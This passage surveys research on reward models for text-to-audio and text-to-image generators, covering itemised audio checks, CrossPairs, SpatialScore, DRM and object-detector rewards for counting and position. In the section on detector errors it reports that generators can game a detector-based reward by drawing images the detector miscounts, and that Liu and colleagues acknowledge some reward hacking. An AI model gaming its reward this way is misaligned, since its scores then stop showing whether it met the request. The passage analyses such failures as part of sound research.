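Kuan and colleagues also tested the judge on recordings that they had joined end to end themselves, so they knew the right answers. They used a smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model to build the training pairs and a larger one to evaluate the results. The smaller model got every sound and the full order right for 66.2% of the three-sound recordings and 43.2% of the four-sound recordings. The larger model did so for 77.5% and 57.6%. The check against human listeners appears to have used the larger model, so the judge that chose the training pairs was probably less accurate than the 93.5% implies.

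Even a perfect generator would not score 100% under such a judge. If the larger model's mistakes are mostly failures to recognise sounds that are there, and generated clips are about as hard to judge as the joined recordings, perfect clips would score about 78% for three sounds and 58% for four.

### One generator, several sets of pairs

Each run in the main experiment starts from the version of TangoFlux before any preference training and uses different training data. Two further variants use the same judge differently. In one, the judge only writes a caption for each clip, and a text model ranks the clips by how closely their captions resemble the prompt. In the other, the generator trains only on the clips that passed every check.

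The table gives the percentage of clips that passed. The first three columns of figures are for three-sound prompts.

| Training data | All sounds present | Order right, if all present | Both right | Both right, four sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 67.9 | 32.8 | 7.6 |
| BATON | 49.8 | 69.3 | 34.5 | 8.3 |
| Itemised checks, passing clips only | 51.5 | 72.0 | 37.1 | 10.1 |
| CLAP ranking | 54.4 | 68.6 | 37.3 | 10.2 |
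| Judge's captions | 53.6 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 9.5 |
| Audio-Alpaca | 57.2 | 71.5 | 40.9 | 11.7 |
| Itemised checks, pairs | 69.1 | 79.6 | 55.0 | 18.4 |

Preference pairs from itemised checks raised the share of fully correct clips from 32.8% to 55.0% for three sounds and from 7.6% to 18.4% for four. Much of this improvement came from completeness rather than order. If order had stayed at 67.9%, the rise in completeness alone would have brought the three-sound figure to 46.9%. Completeness therefore accounts for about 14 of the 22 points, and better ordering for the other eight.

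CLAP ranking gives the cleanest comparison because Kuan and colleagues changed only how they chose the pairs. It raised completeness by six points and correct ordering by less than one. The tests of CLAP would lead us to expect this, since the score can rise when another sound is present but hardly depends on when that sound occurs. The result for captions suggests that a better judge isn't enough. With the same judge, 37.9% of clips were correct when its feedback came through a single description, and 55.0% when it answered separate questions.

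BATON's poor result is much harder to interpret. Its labels come from people rather than a model, but its dataset also differs from the new one in almost every other way. BATON has 2,763 labelled clips, whereas the new training set has 60,000 samples. BATON's clips also come from TANGO, an older generator with its own faults, while the new pairs come from the generator being trained. Audio-Alpaca is also older, and smaller than the new set at about 15,000 pairs. A fair test of human labels would have people label the new clips. Given how often the annotators agreed with the judge, their labels would probably produce many of the same pairs and a similar improvement, at a much higher cost.

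The test prompts may favour the new data as well. Some of the training prompts were templates listing sounds in sequence, and the three- and four-sound tests use similar lists, worded differently but drawn from the same collection of sounds. This similarity could explain part of the new data's lead over BATON and Audio-Alpaca, but not its lead over CLAP ranking, which used the same training prompts.

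Kuan and colleagues also wrote a less formulaic test, the Sound Scene Story Benchmark (S3Bench). Its 1,200 prompts are short narratives with two to four sounds, some of them overlapping. After training with itemised checks, 49.9% of clips were fully correct, compared with 44.1% for Audio-Alpaca, 41.3% for CLAP ranking and 35.3% before training. The lead over Audio-Alpaca was about six points, compared with 14 on the three-sound lists. Among complete clips, correct ordering rose only from 82.3% to 85.1%. On AudioCaps, which has simpler captions, BATON's data did as well on order as the itemised checks (89.5% against 89.1%).

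Another concern is that the training judge and the evaluating judge belong to the same model family. Using different sizes prevents the generator from exploiting the quirks of one particular model, but both judges may classify the same unconvincing bark as a dog. The agreement with people on 150 clips reduces this concern but does not remove it, because clips optimised to score well with a judge can contain errors that are rare in other clips. A judge from another family would have been a useful check, but the only other model the researchers tested, Audio Flamingo 3, was much worse at recognising which sounds were present.

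Human ratings provide some independent support. Three listeners rated 50 clips for relevance to the prompt, and the average was 3.39 before training, 3.55 after training with CLAP ranking and 4.28 after training with itemised checks. Quality ratings hardly changed, so a general impression of better sound probably doesn't explain the increase. But clips can be relevant without having their sounds in the right order, as the results for *Tango 2* showed, so these ratings mainly confirm that the clips fit their prompts better in some respect.

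Two comparisons directly relevant to structural constraints are still missing. One is between asking a judge itemised questions and asking the same judge a single overall question. In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the single question as a reward in GRPO, asking whether the clip contained the sounds that the prompt described. Their main automatic measure of faithfulness was a newer judge's average score on the same question, which rose from 0.651 to 0.737. With CLAP as the reward, it rose to 0.711, so most of the gain did not depend on using the better judge for the reward. They did not measure order separately.

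None of the datasets in the table records which of two clips a listener liked better overall, so that comparison is missing too. CLAP ranking resembles an overall preference because it gives the whole clip a single score, but CLAP has little information about the order of sounds, which a listener may notice. Its failure shows that a global similarity score is a poor guide to order, but not how much ordinary listeners would notice without being asked.

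### From correct pairs to a better generator

Even with good checks, how much the generator improves depends on how developers use them. Training only on clips that had passed made 37.1% of three-sound clips correct, compared with 55.0% when DPO also used the rejected clips. It also made the audio much less like real recordings. A standard measure of that distance on AudioCaps rose from 3.4 to 32.4, while with DPO it was 3.3. Both methods used the same judge and criteria, so the difference came from the last of the three links, between the reward and the generator. BATON's original method had similarly given rejected clips little weight instead of training against them. A later section describes DPO on pairs of texts verified by programs.

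The procedure also needs at least one fully correct clip per prompt to serve as the preferred example. If the generator makes eight clips per prompt and each succeeds independently at the rate in the table, then before training a batch would contain a correct clip about 96% of the time for three sounds but only 47% for four. After training, the figure for four sounds would rise to 80%, so a second round could use many prompts that produced no usable pairs in the first.

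Kuan and colleagues repeated the process for five rounds, generating new clips and building new pairs each time. Completeness and order kept improving, but the gains levelled off after three or four rounds. When they reused the first round's pairs instead, performance began to fall after the second round and sound quality deteriorated. The old pairs were still correct, but they no longer reflected the mistakes the generator was making.

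## Whether image reward models can count and locate objects

Image models have a weakness much like CLAP's insensitivity to the order of sounds. CLIP, an older model, compares images with text the way CLAP compares sounds with text, and several well-known image reward models are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images. Some of these reward models learned from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so if overall preferences teach models to count and locate objects, the effect should be visible in them. Su and colleagues tested this in November 2026.

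### One image and two captions

A reward model normally scores two images for one prompt, but it may score the image with the right number of dogs higher because that image also looks better. Su and colleagues therefore kept the image fixed and changed the text. The reward model scores a photo of three dogs twice, once with the caption "three dogs" and once with "four dogs", and passes if the first score is higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

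They converted several existing tests to this format. CV-Count and CountBench test counting, with CountBench going up to ten. CV-Relation and WhatsUp test position, such as whether one object is above or below another. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests word order with pairs of captions that use the same words, such as "a tree in a shopping cart" and "a shopping cart in a tree", and a photo for each caption.

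The table shows how often, in percent, each model scored the right caption higher. The last row shows how often each model's scores matched people's choices between two images in ImageRewardDB, a preference dataset. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model, included for comparison.

| Test | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Count | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
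| CountBench | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| CV-Relation | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| WhatsUp | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Winoground | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| People's choices | 57.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 56.6 |

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 did no better than guessing on position. Their counting results were mixed. They scored between 52.8% and 56.2% on CV-Count but between 63.4% and 79.9% on CountBench, so they are somewhat sensitive to number. However, CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, beat all three on both counting tests. PickScore and HPSv2 started from CLIP, although perhaps not from the same version, and there is no sign that learning from people's choices made them better at counting.

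HPSv3 did much better, but it also started from a far more capable model.

### What preference training does to a capable model

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons to train HPSv3. In the newly annotated part of the data, between 9 and 19 annotators chose one image from each pair, considering aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. Each annotator gave a single answer covering all three criteria, rather than judging faithfulness to the prompt separately.

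Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they took to be its base model. They asked Qwen whether each picture was a good image of the caption and used the probability of "yes" as its score. HPSv3 agreed with people's choices about ten points more often than Qwen. But HPSv3 scored 66.9% on Winoground against Qwen's 83.4%, 85.9% on WhatsUp against 97.0%, and 62.7% on CV-Count against 70.5%. CountBench was an exception, with 87.2% for HPSv3 and 85.9% for Qwen.

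This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because some of the gap could be a difference between two generations of Qwen. Ma and colleagues report in their paper that HPSv3 started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B. The confusion may come from their public page for the model, which lists a Qwen2.5 model in one place and Qwen2-VL-7B in another.

A smaller experiment avoids the problem. Su and colleagues themselves trained another vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, on about 120,000 comparisons from ImageRewardDB. Its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 73.2% on WhatsUp, but only from 60.4% to 59.0% on CV-Count, and it stayed at about 83% on CountBench. SmolVLM2, which is from a different family, showed the same pattern, losing 16.6 points on WhatsUp and 3.3 on CV-Count.

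So preference training lowered position scores much more than counting scores. On CV-Count, the small models' scores had little room to fall, since they began only 10 to 13 points above chance. That doesn't explain the result on CountBench, where Qwen3-2B began well above chance and its score didn't fall.

### Remedies that left the data alone

Su and colleagues used Qwen3-2B to try three of the standard methods for keeping a model from losing old abilities while it learns a new task.

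The simplest remedy is to change the model less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. LoRA at ranks 8 and 2, and training only the last four layers, preserved slightly more visual ability than ordinary training but predicted preferences less well. None of these versions came near the original model's visual ability. Versions saved earlier in training did even worse on the visual tests, so the damage evidently happens early and isn't caused by training for too long.

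They also tried averaging the weights of the original and trained models:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × trained weights

The merged models did worse on the visual tests than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict, especially when λ was small, although averaging models this way sometimes combines their strengths. One possible reason is that the final scoring layer always came from the trained model, so at small λ it received internal features quite unlike those it was trained on.

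The remaining method preserved most of the visual ability. Su and colleagues kept the probability of "yes" as the score and trained it on the preference pairs, without adding a scoring layer. The resulting model predicted people's choices about two percentage points less accurately than one with a scoring layer. This may be partly because a probability lies between 0 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 1, and the Bradley–Terry model can't give any preference a probability above σ(1), or about 73%.

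### Pairs that share an image

The remedy that worked was adding a new kind of training data, which Su and colleagues call CrossPairs. Each one consists of an image with a right and a wrong caption, the same format as their test. The reward model learns from CrossPairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss as from ordinary pairs.

To see why this helps, split the score of image x for prompt c into two parts:

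r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures qualities such as sharpness that have nothing to do with the request. The remainder, m(x, c), depends on the prompt as well. For an ordinary pair, with images x₁ and x₂ and a single prompt, the difference in scores is

r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c) = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)]

As with the café's two drafts, a single choice doesn't show which of the two parts, a or m, explains the preference. If the prompt asks for three apples and raters prefer a glossy picture of three to a dull picture of four, training can fit that choice by raising either a for the gloss or m for the correct number.

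With one image and two captions, the difference becomes

r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂) = [a(x) + m(x, c₁)] − [a(x) + m(x, c₂)] = m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)

The image-only part of the reward cancels in a CrossPair, so the model can reduce the loss only by improving m, not by giving glossy images higher scores.

Because a(x) averages over prompts, m still includes anything in the score that depends on the prompt alone. If wrong captions tended to contain larger numbers, for example, a model could do well without using the image, by giving lower scores to captions with large numbers. Su and colleagues' counting pairs make this harder because the wrong number is one above or one below the true one, but they don't rule it out completely.

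The final mix contained 157,209 pairs, of which 76% were ordinary comparisons from ImageRewardDB. The rest came from existing datasets and needed no new annotation. Of these, 10,318 were about counting, 10,750 were about colours and other attributes, and 16,376 were about spatial relations, where the wrong caption typically swapped left for right or above for under.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3-2B, again as percentages.

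| Test | Before training | Preferences only | Preferences and CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Count | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| CV-Relation | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| People's choices | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

Counting improved well beyond the original model's level, and the WhatsUp score recovered completely. The CV-Relation score fell, which is odd because many of the new pairs concerned spatial relations. The same pairs raised SmolVLM2's CV-Relation score from 55.5% to 62.9%, so the drop may be specific to Qwen3-2B.

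To test whether the pairing itself mattered, Su and colleagues also trained a version on the same sources in their original question-and-answer form, alongside the usual preference pairs. It reached 67.7% on CV-Count and 80.8% on WhatsUp. Most of the gain in counting therefore came from training on annotated counts in any form, while the pairs made a larger difference for position.

As the last row of the table shows, a reward model that is much better at counting is no better at predicting people's choices. On another preference dataset, Pick-a-Pic, the figures were 63.6% with CrossPairs and 63.2% without, a difference of two pairs out of 500. If a wrong count had often decided which image people chose, better counting would probably have helped at least a little. Either few pairs in these datasets differ in count, or the people comparing them gave the count little weight. In both cases,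 a reward model could learn little about counting from these choices.

### From better scores to better images

A reward model can improve on a test without becoming more useful for producing images. Su and colleagues first used their CrossPairs model for best-of-n selection and checked the results with GenEval's object detector. Given 50 images per prompt from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, the model selected a correct one 78.1% of the time. The next best scorer, at 75.7%, was CLIP, which had no preference training. With another generator, SD-Turbo, the CrossPairs model reached 64.5% and HPSv3 62.4%, while CLIP came last.

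These gains are modest, and with only four images to choose from they were within the noise. On FLUX.1-Schnell, going from 4 images to 50 raised the CrossPairs model's accuracy from 71.8% to 78.1%, but PickScore's only from 70.1% to 71.6%. PickScore's smaller gain is to be expected, because its score hardly depends on whether an image is correct.

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger difference. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on ordinary user prompts, using one of the two versions of their reward model. With the version trained only on preferences, GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50, whereas with CrossPairs it rose to 61.5%. Both sets of images scored 6.42 on an automatic measure of aesthetics, so the improvement doesn't seem to have made the images less attractive.

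Yet the two reward models had differed only slightly in best-of-n selection. This is probably because selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the generator towards whatever scores well, so a small bias in the score can add up over many updates.

GenEval's overall accuracy also covers colours and the presence of objects, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from structure. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the CrossPairs model's lead over other reward models was largest for position and number, the constraints its extra training data targeted. However, training only on preferences doesn't always harm structure. The next section describes a preference-trained model that raised counting accuracy.

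### Pairs that differ in spatial relations

A reward model can also learn about position from pairs of images if the pairs differ mainly in position. Tang, Feng and colleagues built more than 80,000 such pairs and used them to train a reward model called SpatialScore (*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, February 2026).

GPT-5 wrote prompts describing several objects and their positions, then changed one or more of the spatial relations. In one prompt, a frying pan is on the left burner of a stove and a kettle is on the right, and in the altered version they are swapped. The same generator produced both images in each pair, which avoids systematic differences in style. The image from the original prompt is the preferred one.

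Tango 2 used the same method with reordered audio prompts, but nobody checked whether the sounds in each clip came in the right order. Tang and colleagues had people review every pair and discard it if the preferred image broke any relation in its prompt, or if the altered prompt had produced the same layout as the original.

The reward model is conventional. It is Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned with LoRA and the Bradley–Terry loss. Like HPSv3, it predicts a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single number.

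Tang and colleagues tested it on 365 new pairs made the same way, counting how often each model favoured the image with the right layout.

| Model | One relation changed | Two or three changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.433 | 0.491 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.439 | 0.513 | 0.479 |
| PickScore | 0.461 | 0.551 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 0.572 | 0.632 | 0.602 |
| HPSv3 | 0.606 | 0.697 | 0.652 |
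| GPT-5, prompted | 0.855 | 0.924 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.933 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| SpatialScore | 0.939 | 0.978 | 0.958 |

With 365 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the overall results for HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore are consistent with chance. SpatialScore reached 0.958, although it had the advantage of training on pairs made with the same generators and procedure. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was two or three pairs. Tang and colleagues didn't use commercial models like Gemini as rewards because reinforcement learning needs so many judgements that they would be too expensive.

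They then trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using SpatialScore as the reward. On GenEval, which was not used in training, accuracy on position rose from 0.19 to 0.37, so almost two thirds of the images were still wrong. Counting rose from 0.70 to 0.88, although the pairs were not designed to vary the number of objects. Perhaps a missing or extra object often makes the layout wrong too, so rewarding the right layout indirectly rewards the right number.

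CrossPairs and SpatialScore both use the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that fits ordinary preference data, so the form of the reward model does not prevent it from learning structure. Whether it does depends on whether the pairs isolate the constraint, either by holding the image fixed or by generating two images that differ mainly in layout. But the labels in these pairs, like those on Lambert's goldfish poems, record correctness rather than overall preference. They mark which caption is true or which image follows the prompt. The two projects therefore show that pairwise training can teach counting and position, but they do not show that overall preferences can teach them.

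### Whether captions are a fair test

Nobody using a reward model asks it to choose between captions. It ranks images for a fixed prompt, and a model could do this well while failing Su and colleagues' test. Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores:

| | Prompt: three apples | Prompt: four apples |
|---|---|---|
| Image with three apples | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Image with four apples | 0.5 | 2.5 |

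For each prompt, the correct image scores higher, so the model ranks images perfectly. But both images score higher with "four apples", so the model chooses the right caption only half the time. This happens because the model adds a bonus for the prompt "four apples" whatever the image shows. Ordinary preference training can't correct this, because it compares two images under the same prompt and the bonus cancels.

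This might account for some of the apparent damage from preference training. In Su and colleagues' runs, the part of the model that processes the image stayed frozen, so information about position still reached the later layers. HPSv3 also scored a suspiciously low 79.9% on a test where the wrong caption mentions an extra object, while the much smaller ImageReward scored 96.1%. The wrong caption is always the longer one in that test, so a bonus for detailed prompts would produce errors there without affecting how HPSv3 ranks images.

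Other evidence suggests that choosing images is no easier. Thrush and colleagues gave models two images and two captions, and tested whether they could choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. CLIP chose both captions correctly in 30.75% of items but both images correctly in only 10.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Even if it chose one of the two images correctly in all the remaining items, it would be right in only about 55% of its image choices. This is probably because one image often scores higher with either caption, which is the effect of a(x) again.

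Tang and colleagues' results are a more direct check, because their pairs consist of images. ImageReward and PickScore were at chance on position there too, as was a later version of HPSv2, so the caption test did not understate these models' ability. HPSv3 got 65% of the image pairs right, compared with 79% and 86% on the two caption tests of position. Tang and colleagues' prompts are longer and describe more objects, but the caption test seems to have been easier, at least for HPSv3.

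The size of the loss from preference training is less certain. HPSv3 did slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the image pairs, at 0.652 against 0.602, but about ten points worse on the caption tests of position. The prompt may have put Qwen at a disadvantage on the image pairs, because it had to compare both images at once and choose the better one. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that some open models depend heavily on the order of the images in such comparisons. One was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 34.8% in the other. Tang and colleagues averaged over both orders, which is fair but pulls the score of an order-dependent model towards 50%, even if the model can identify the layout correctly.

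MJ-Bench also provides the best evidence on counting. Each pair has two images for the same prompt, and people verified which one follows the prompt better. Su and colleagues' model trained only on preferences picked the better image in 66.1% of the counting pairs and 67.1% of the spatial ones. Adding CrossPairs raised both figures to 75.0%. Because the two images share a prompt, a bonus for certain captions can't explain the gain, so the model must have become better at matching images to prompts.

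The 66.1% is also somewhat higher than the same model's 59.0% on CV-Count, so swapping captions may understate how well preference-trained models rank images by number. But the two tests use different images, and there is no MJ-Bench figure for Qwen3-2B before preference training. A counting test built like Winoground, with two images and two captions, would give a clearer answer, because adding the right caption's lead over the wrong one for both images cancels the parts of the score that depend only on the image or only on the prompt. In the apple example, the leads are −1.0 and 2.0, and their sum of 1.0 correctly shows that the model distinguishes three apples from four.

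## Training image generators to count: preference scores and object detectors

Su and colleagues' preference-only reward model made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium worse on GenEval, but a different one had made the same generator much better earlier in 2026. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the generator's counting accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Attribute binding, which tests whether each object has the colour the prompt gives it, rose from 0.52 to 0.70. This is some of the best evidence that overall preferences can teach a generator to count.

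### A reward model made from a generator

Most image reward models start from CLIP or a vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues argue that such models capture what an image contains better than how it looks. They reasoned that a network that can generate good images must have learned a lot about composition and detail, so they built their reward model from an image generator. Their diffusion-based reward model (DRM) consists of the main network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without its last three layers, and a small network that turns the output into one score.

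DRM learned from 1.4 million image pairs from the dataset behind HPSv3 and parts of the Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward data. Training added noise to both images in each pair and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to their scores. The amount of noise varied at random, so DRM also learned to compare unfinished images. On one set of test pairs, it agreed with people's choices 74.0% of the time for clean images and 65.1% for very noisy ones. Starting from the generator's pretrained weights clearly helped. At the same image size, that version reached 71.9% after one pass through the data, while a copy that started from random weights reached only 63.0% after three.

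Because DRM can score unfinished images, Zhang and colleagues could also change how GRPO assigns credit. A diffusion generator removes noise over many steps, and ordinary GRPO gives every step the same credit, based on the finished image. In the step-wise version, the generator produces six slightly different continuations at each step. DRM scores them, and each continuation's adjusted reward depends on how its score compares with the average of the six. A continuation in which an extra knife starts to form can be penalized immediately, provided that the extra knife lowers its DRM score.

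### What the DRM result leaves open

How impressive the gain is depends on the training prompts, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify. They say only that their test sets match those in *Flow-GRPO*, where Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same generator on several tasks. If the training prompts resembled GenEval's, such as "a photo of four knives", the generator would have been trained on counting constantly, and even a slight preference for the right number could have added up. If they were ordinary user prompts, few would have specified a number, and the gain would be more surprising. The paper's sample images come from prompts like "A lemon with a McDonald's hat", which is weak evidence that the training prompts were ordinary too.

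The size of the gain is also a little uncertain. Zhang and colleagues took the starting figure of 0.50 from Liu and colleagues instead of measuring it themselves. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 0.59 for the same generator in *SpatialReward*, so differences in measurement could account for up to nine of the 30 points. Zhang and colleagues also report GenEval results only for DRM combined with step-wise training, so it is unclear whether an older reward model would have done as well.

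PickScore, an older preference score, seems to have improved counting substantially, though less than an object detector did. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained the generator with PickScore as the reward, apparently on ordinary prompts such as "a woman on top of a horse". They didn't report a GenEval score for this run, but Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, later tested how well that generator counts. They compared how often a generator draws a given number of objects when asked for that number with how often it draws that number when asked for a different one. For requests of two to four objects, training on PickScore raised the difference by 22 percentage points, while training on an object detector's verdict raised it by 32.

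This effect is surprisingly large for a reward model that did little better than guessing on one of Su and colleagues' two counting tests. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it, because a third version of the generator, which Liu and colleagues trained to render text correctly, gained only five points.

### Different rewards on the same prompts

Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards, using the same 100,000 prompts about spatial relations and the same settings each time. One reward was their own SpatialReward, which relies on object detectors. The table shows GenEval accuracy after training.

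| Reward | Counting | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| PickScore | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| SpatialReward | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

PickScore and ImageReward both learned from people's preferences, but PickScore again improved counting while ImageReward made it slightly worse. UnifiedReward, which is built on a vision-language model, improved counting more than the detectors did. But it is meant for judging image understanding as well as generation, so it isn't a clean example of learning from overall preferences.

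PickScore and DRM both helped much more with counting than with position. DRM raised position accuracy only from 0.24 to 0.37. This is possibly because counting errors often leave visible flaws. A generator that fails to draw four knives may produce two blades sharing a handle, and a rater who never counts can still dislike the result. A bench on the wrong side of a bear looks normal. If this is right, part of the improvement in counting comes from cleaner objects, and a preference score might still be just as high for five well-drawn knives as for four.

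ImageReward doesn't fit this explanation, because it raised position accuracy from 0.28 to 0.70 but didn't help with counting. The improvement in position is also odd, because ImageReward performed at chance on position in both Su and colleagues' and Tang and colleagues' tests. Perhaps reinforcement learning on many prompts about position amplified a sensitivity too small for those tests to detect. Whatever the reason, it is hard to predict which constraints a preference score will teach.

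### Rewarding a detector's count

Liu and colleagues' main run used GenEval's object detector as the reward. Generators of this kind normally turn a given starting noise into one fixed image, so the researchers added randomness at each step to give GRPO a varied group of images to compare. The generator made 24 images per prompt, and for counting prompts the reward was

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

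If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the image contains five, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For prompts that specify positions, an image earns part of the reward for having the right number of objects and the rest only if they are also in the right place.

Counting accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.95, a gain 1.5 times as large as DRM's. Position accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99, almost six times DRM's gain.

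Other groups penalise errors more steeply. SpatialReward's score for a count is

reward = exp(−|number drawn − number requested|)

so five giraffes instead of four earn e^(−1), or about 0.37. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-CoG*, divide the error by a constant τ first, which makes the penalty adjustable:

reward = exp(−|number drawn − number requested| / τ)

They don't give a value for τ. With τ = 1 the five giraffes would again score 0.37, and with τ = 2 they would score 0.61. The published formula also lacks the minus sign, which must be a misprint, since without it larger errors would score higher.

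All three rewards score how close an image comes to meeting a structural constraint, which helps when every image in a group is wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the images contain five, five, six and seven. An all-or-nothing reward would give all four images the same score, leaving GRPO no differences to train on. With a graded reward, the images with five giraffes score above the group's average, so training makes the generator more likely to produce images like them.

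The steepness of the reward matters when some images have the right count. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the group of images contains four, five, five and six, Liu and colleagues' formula gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. GRPO adjusts these to about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the images with five giraffes have no influence. With the exponential formula and τ = 1, the adjusted values are about +1.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −1.0, so the images with five giraffes are discouraged too.

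Nobody seems to have compared the formulas directly. Li and colleagues' generator, Show-o, improved from 66% to 81% on GenEval's counting prompts. But we can't tell how much the counting formula contributed, because training also rewarded the generator's reasoning about the prompt and its intermediate steps, and the finished image was judged partly by a human-preference score.

### Counting accuracy and image quality

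A detector's count doesn't depend on whether an image is attractive, so something else has to preserve the image's appearance. Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty. Without it, the generator still reached 0.95 on GenEval, but its score on an automatic measure of visual flaws, where higher is better, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, that score was 4.01, the aesthetics score fell only from 5.39 to 5.25, and PickScore's rating hardly changed. The penalty slowed training but didn't reduce accuracy.

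Training on PickScore had the opposite weakness. The aesthetic score rose to 5.92 with the penalty and 6.15 without it, but without the penalty the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced almost the same picture. Both kinds of reward therefore need a penalty.

### When the detector is wrong

Liu and colleagues used GenEval's detector for both training and testing, so the generator could have improved its score by producing images that the detector miscounts. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and normally ignores boxes below a confidence threshold. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the image contains a fifth, half hidden behind another, the detector may miss it or merge the two into one box, and the image receives a full score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

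Most of the improvement appears real, though. Yue and Vance measured their figure of 32 percentage points with a different detector, SAM 3, and on everyday objects outside GenEval's prompts.

Missed objects distort the reward more as the requested number grows. Suppose a detector finds each object with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and never detects one that isn't there. It would count four objects correctly 66% of the time and count five as four 33% of the time, so a generator rewarded for a count of exactly four would still do better by drawing four than five. But it would count twelve objects correctly only 28% of the time and count thirteen as twelve 37% of the time. A generator rewarded for a count of exactly twelve would then do better by drawing thirteen.

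Real errors are less regular, because detectors sometimes miss a whole crowd. Yue and Vance tested detectors on composite images containing a known number of objects, choosing object types that SAM 3 could detect. With 30 objects, SAM 3 counted correctly in 83% of the images in one set, and Grounding DINO in 40%. The detectors had more trouble with generated images. When the researchers asked the generator FLUX.2 [klein] for 12 to 30 objects, SAM 3 found none in 39% of the images. Grounding DINO counted fewer objects when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, although people found that the crowds had grown. Li and colleagues use Grounding DINO for their reward, so training on requests of this size could push a generator in the wrong direction.

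### Narrow prompts

Using a detector also requires specifying what it should look for. GenEval's prompts follow fixed templates, which makes this easy, and Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with the same scripts, removing any that also appeared in the test. Training on 60 types of object also raised counting accuracy on 20 other types from 0.53 to 0.86, so the skill carried over to new objects. On T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts are more varied, the score for number rose only from 0.59 to 0.68. The two benchmarks score images differently, but much of the near-perfect GenEval result probably depends on familiar phrasing.

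To avoid relying on the templates, Zhou and colleagues built SpatialReward, which uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to turn any prompt into a list of objects, numbers, attributes and relations. Detectors then check the objects, and another vision-language model uses the detectors' bounding boxes to judge relations that can't be determined by simple geometry, such as the difference between "on" and "above". Removing the detectors lowered overall GenEval accuracy from 95.2% to 70.3%, while removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 94.2%.

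The added flexibility creates more chances for error, since the first model can misread the prompt and the last can misjudge a relation. On 500 images that people had marked as showing the right or wrong spatial relation, SpatialReward agreed with them 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of the other reward models.

### Numbers above ten

Liu and colleagues raised a generator's counting accuracy to 0.95 with only a small LoRA correction, so the generator must already have had most of what it needed. For small numbers, this largely rules out the possibility that generators miscount because of how they represent numbers rather than because of the feedback, in which case better rewards would not help much.

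Image generators do much worse with larger numbers. In early 2025, Guo, Huo and colleagues had people check the output of 15 generators for *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*. They counted a request as successful if any of four images had the right number of objects. Success rates were roughly 60% to 80% for one to five objects, but nearly all the generators fell below 10% for 11 to 15. Rewording the prompts generally didn't help.

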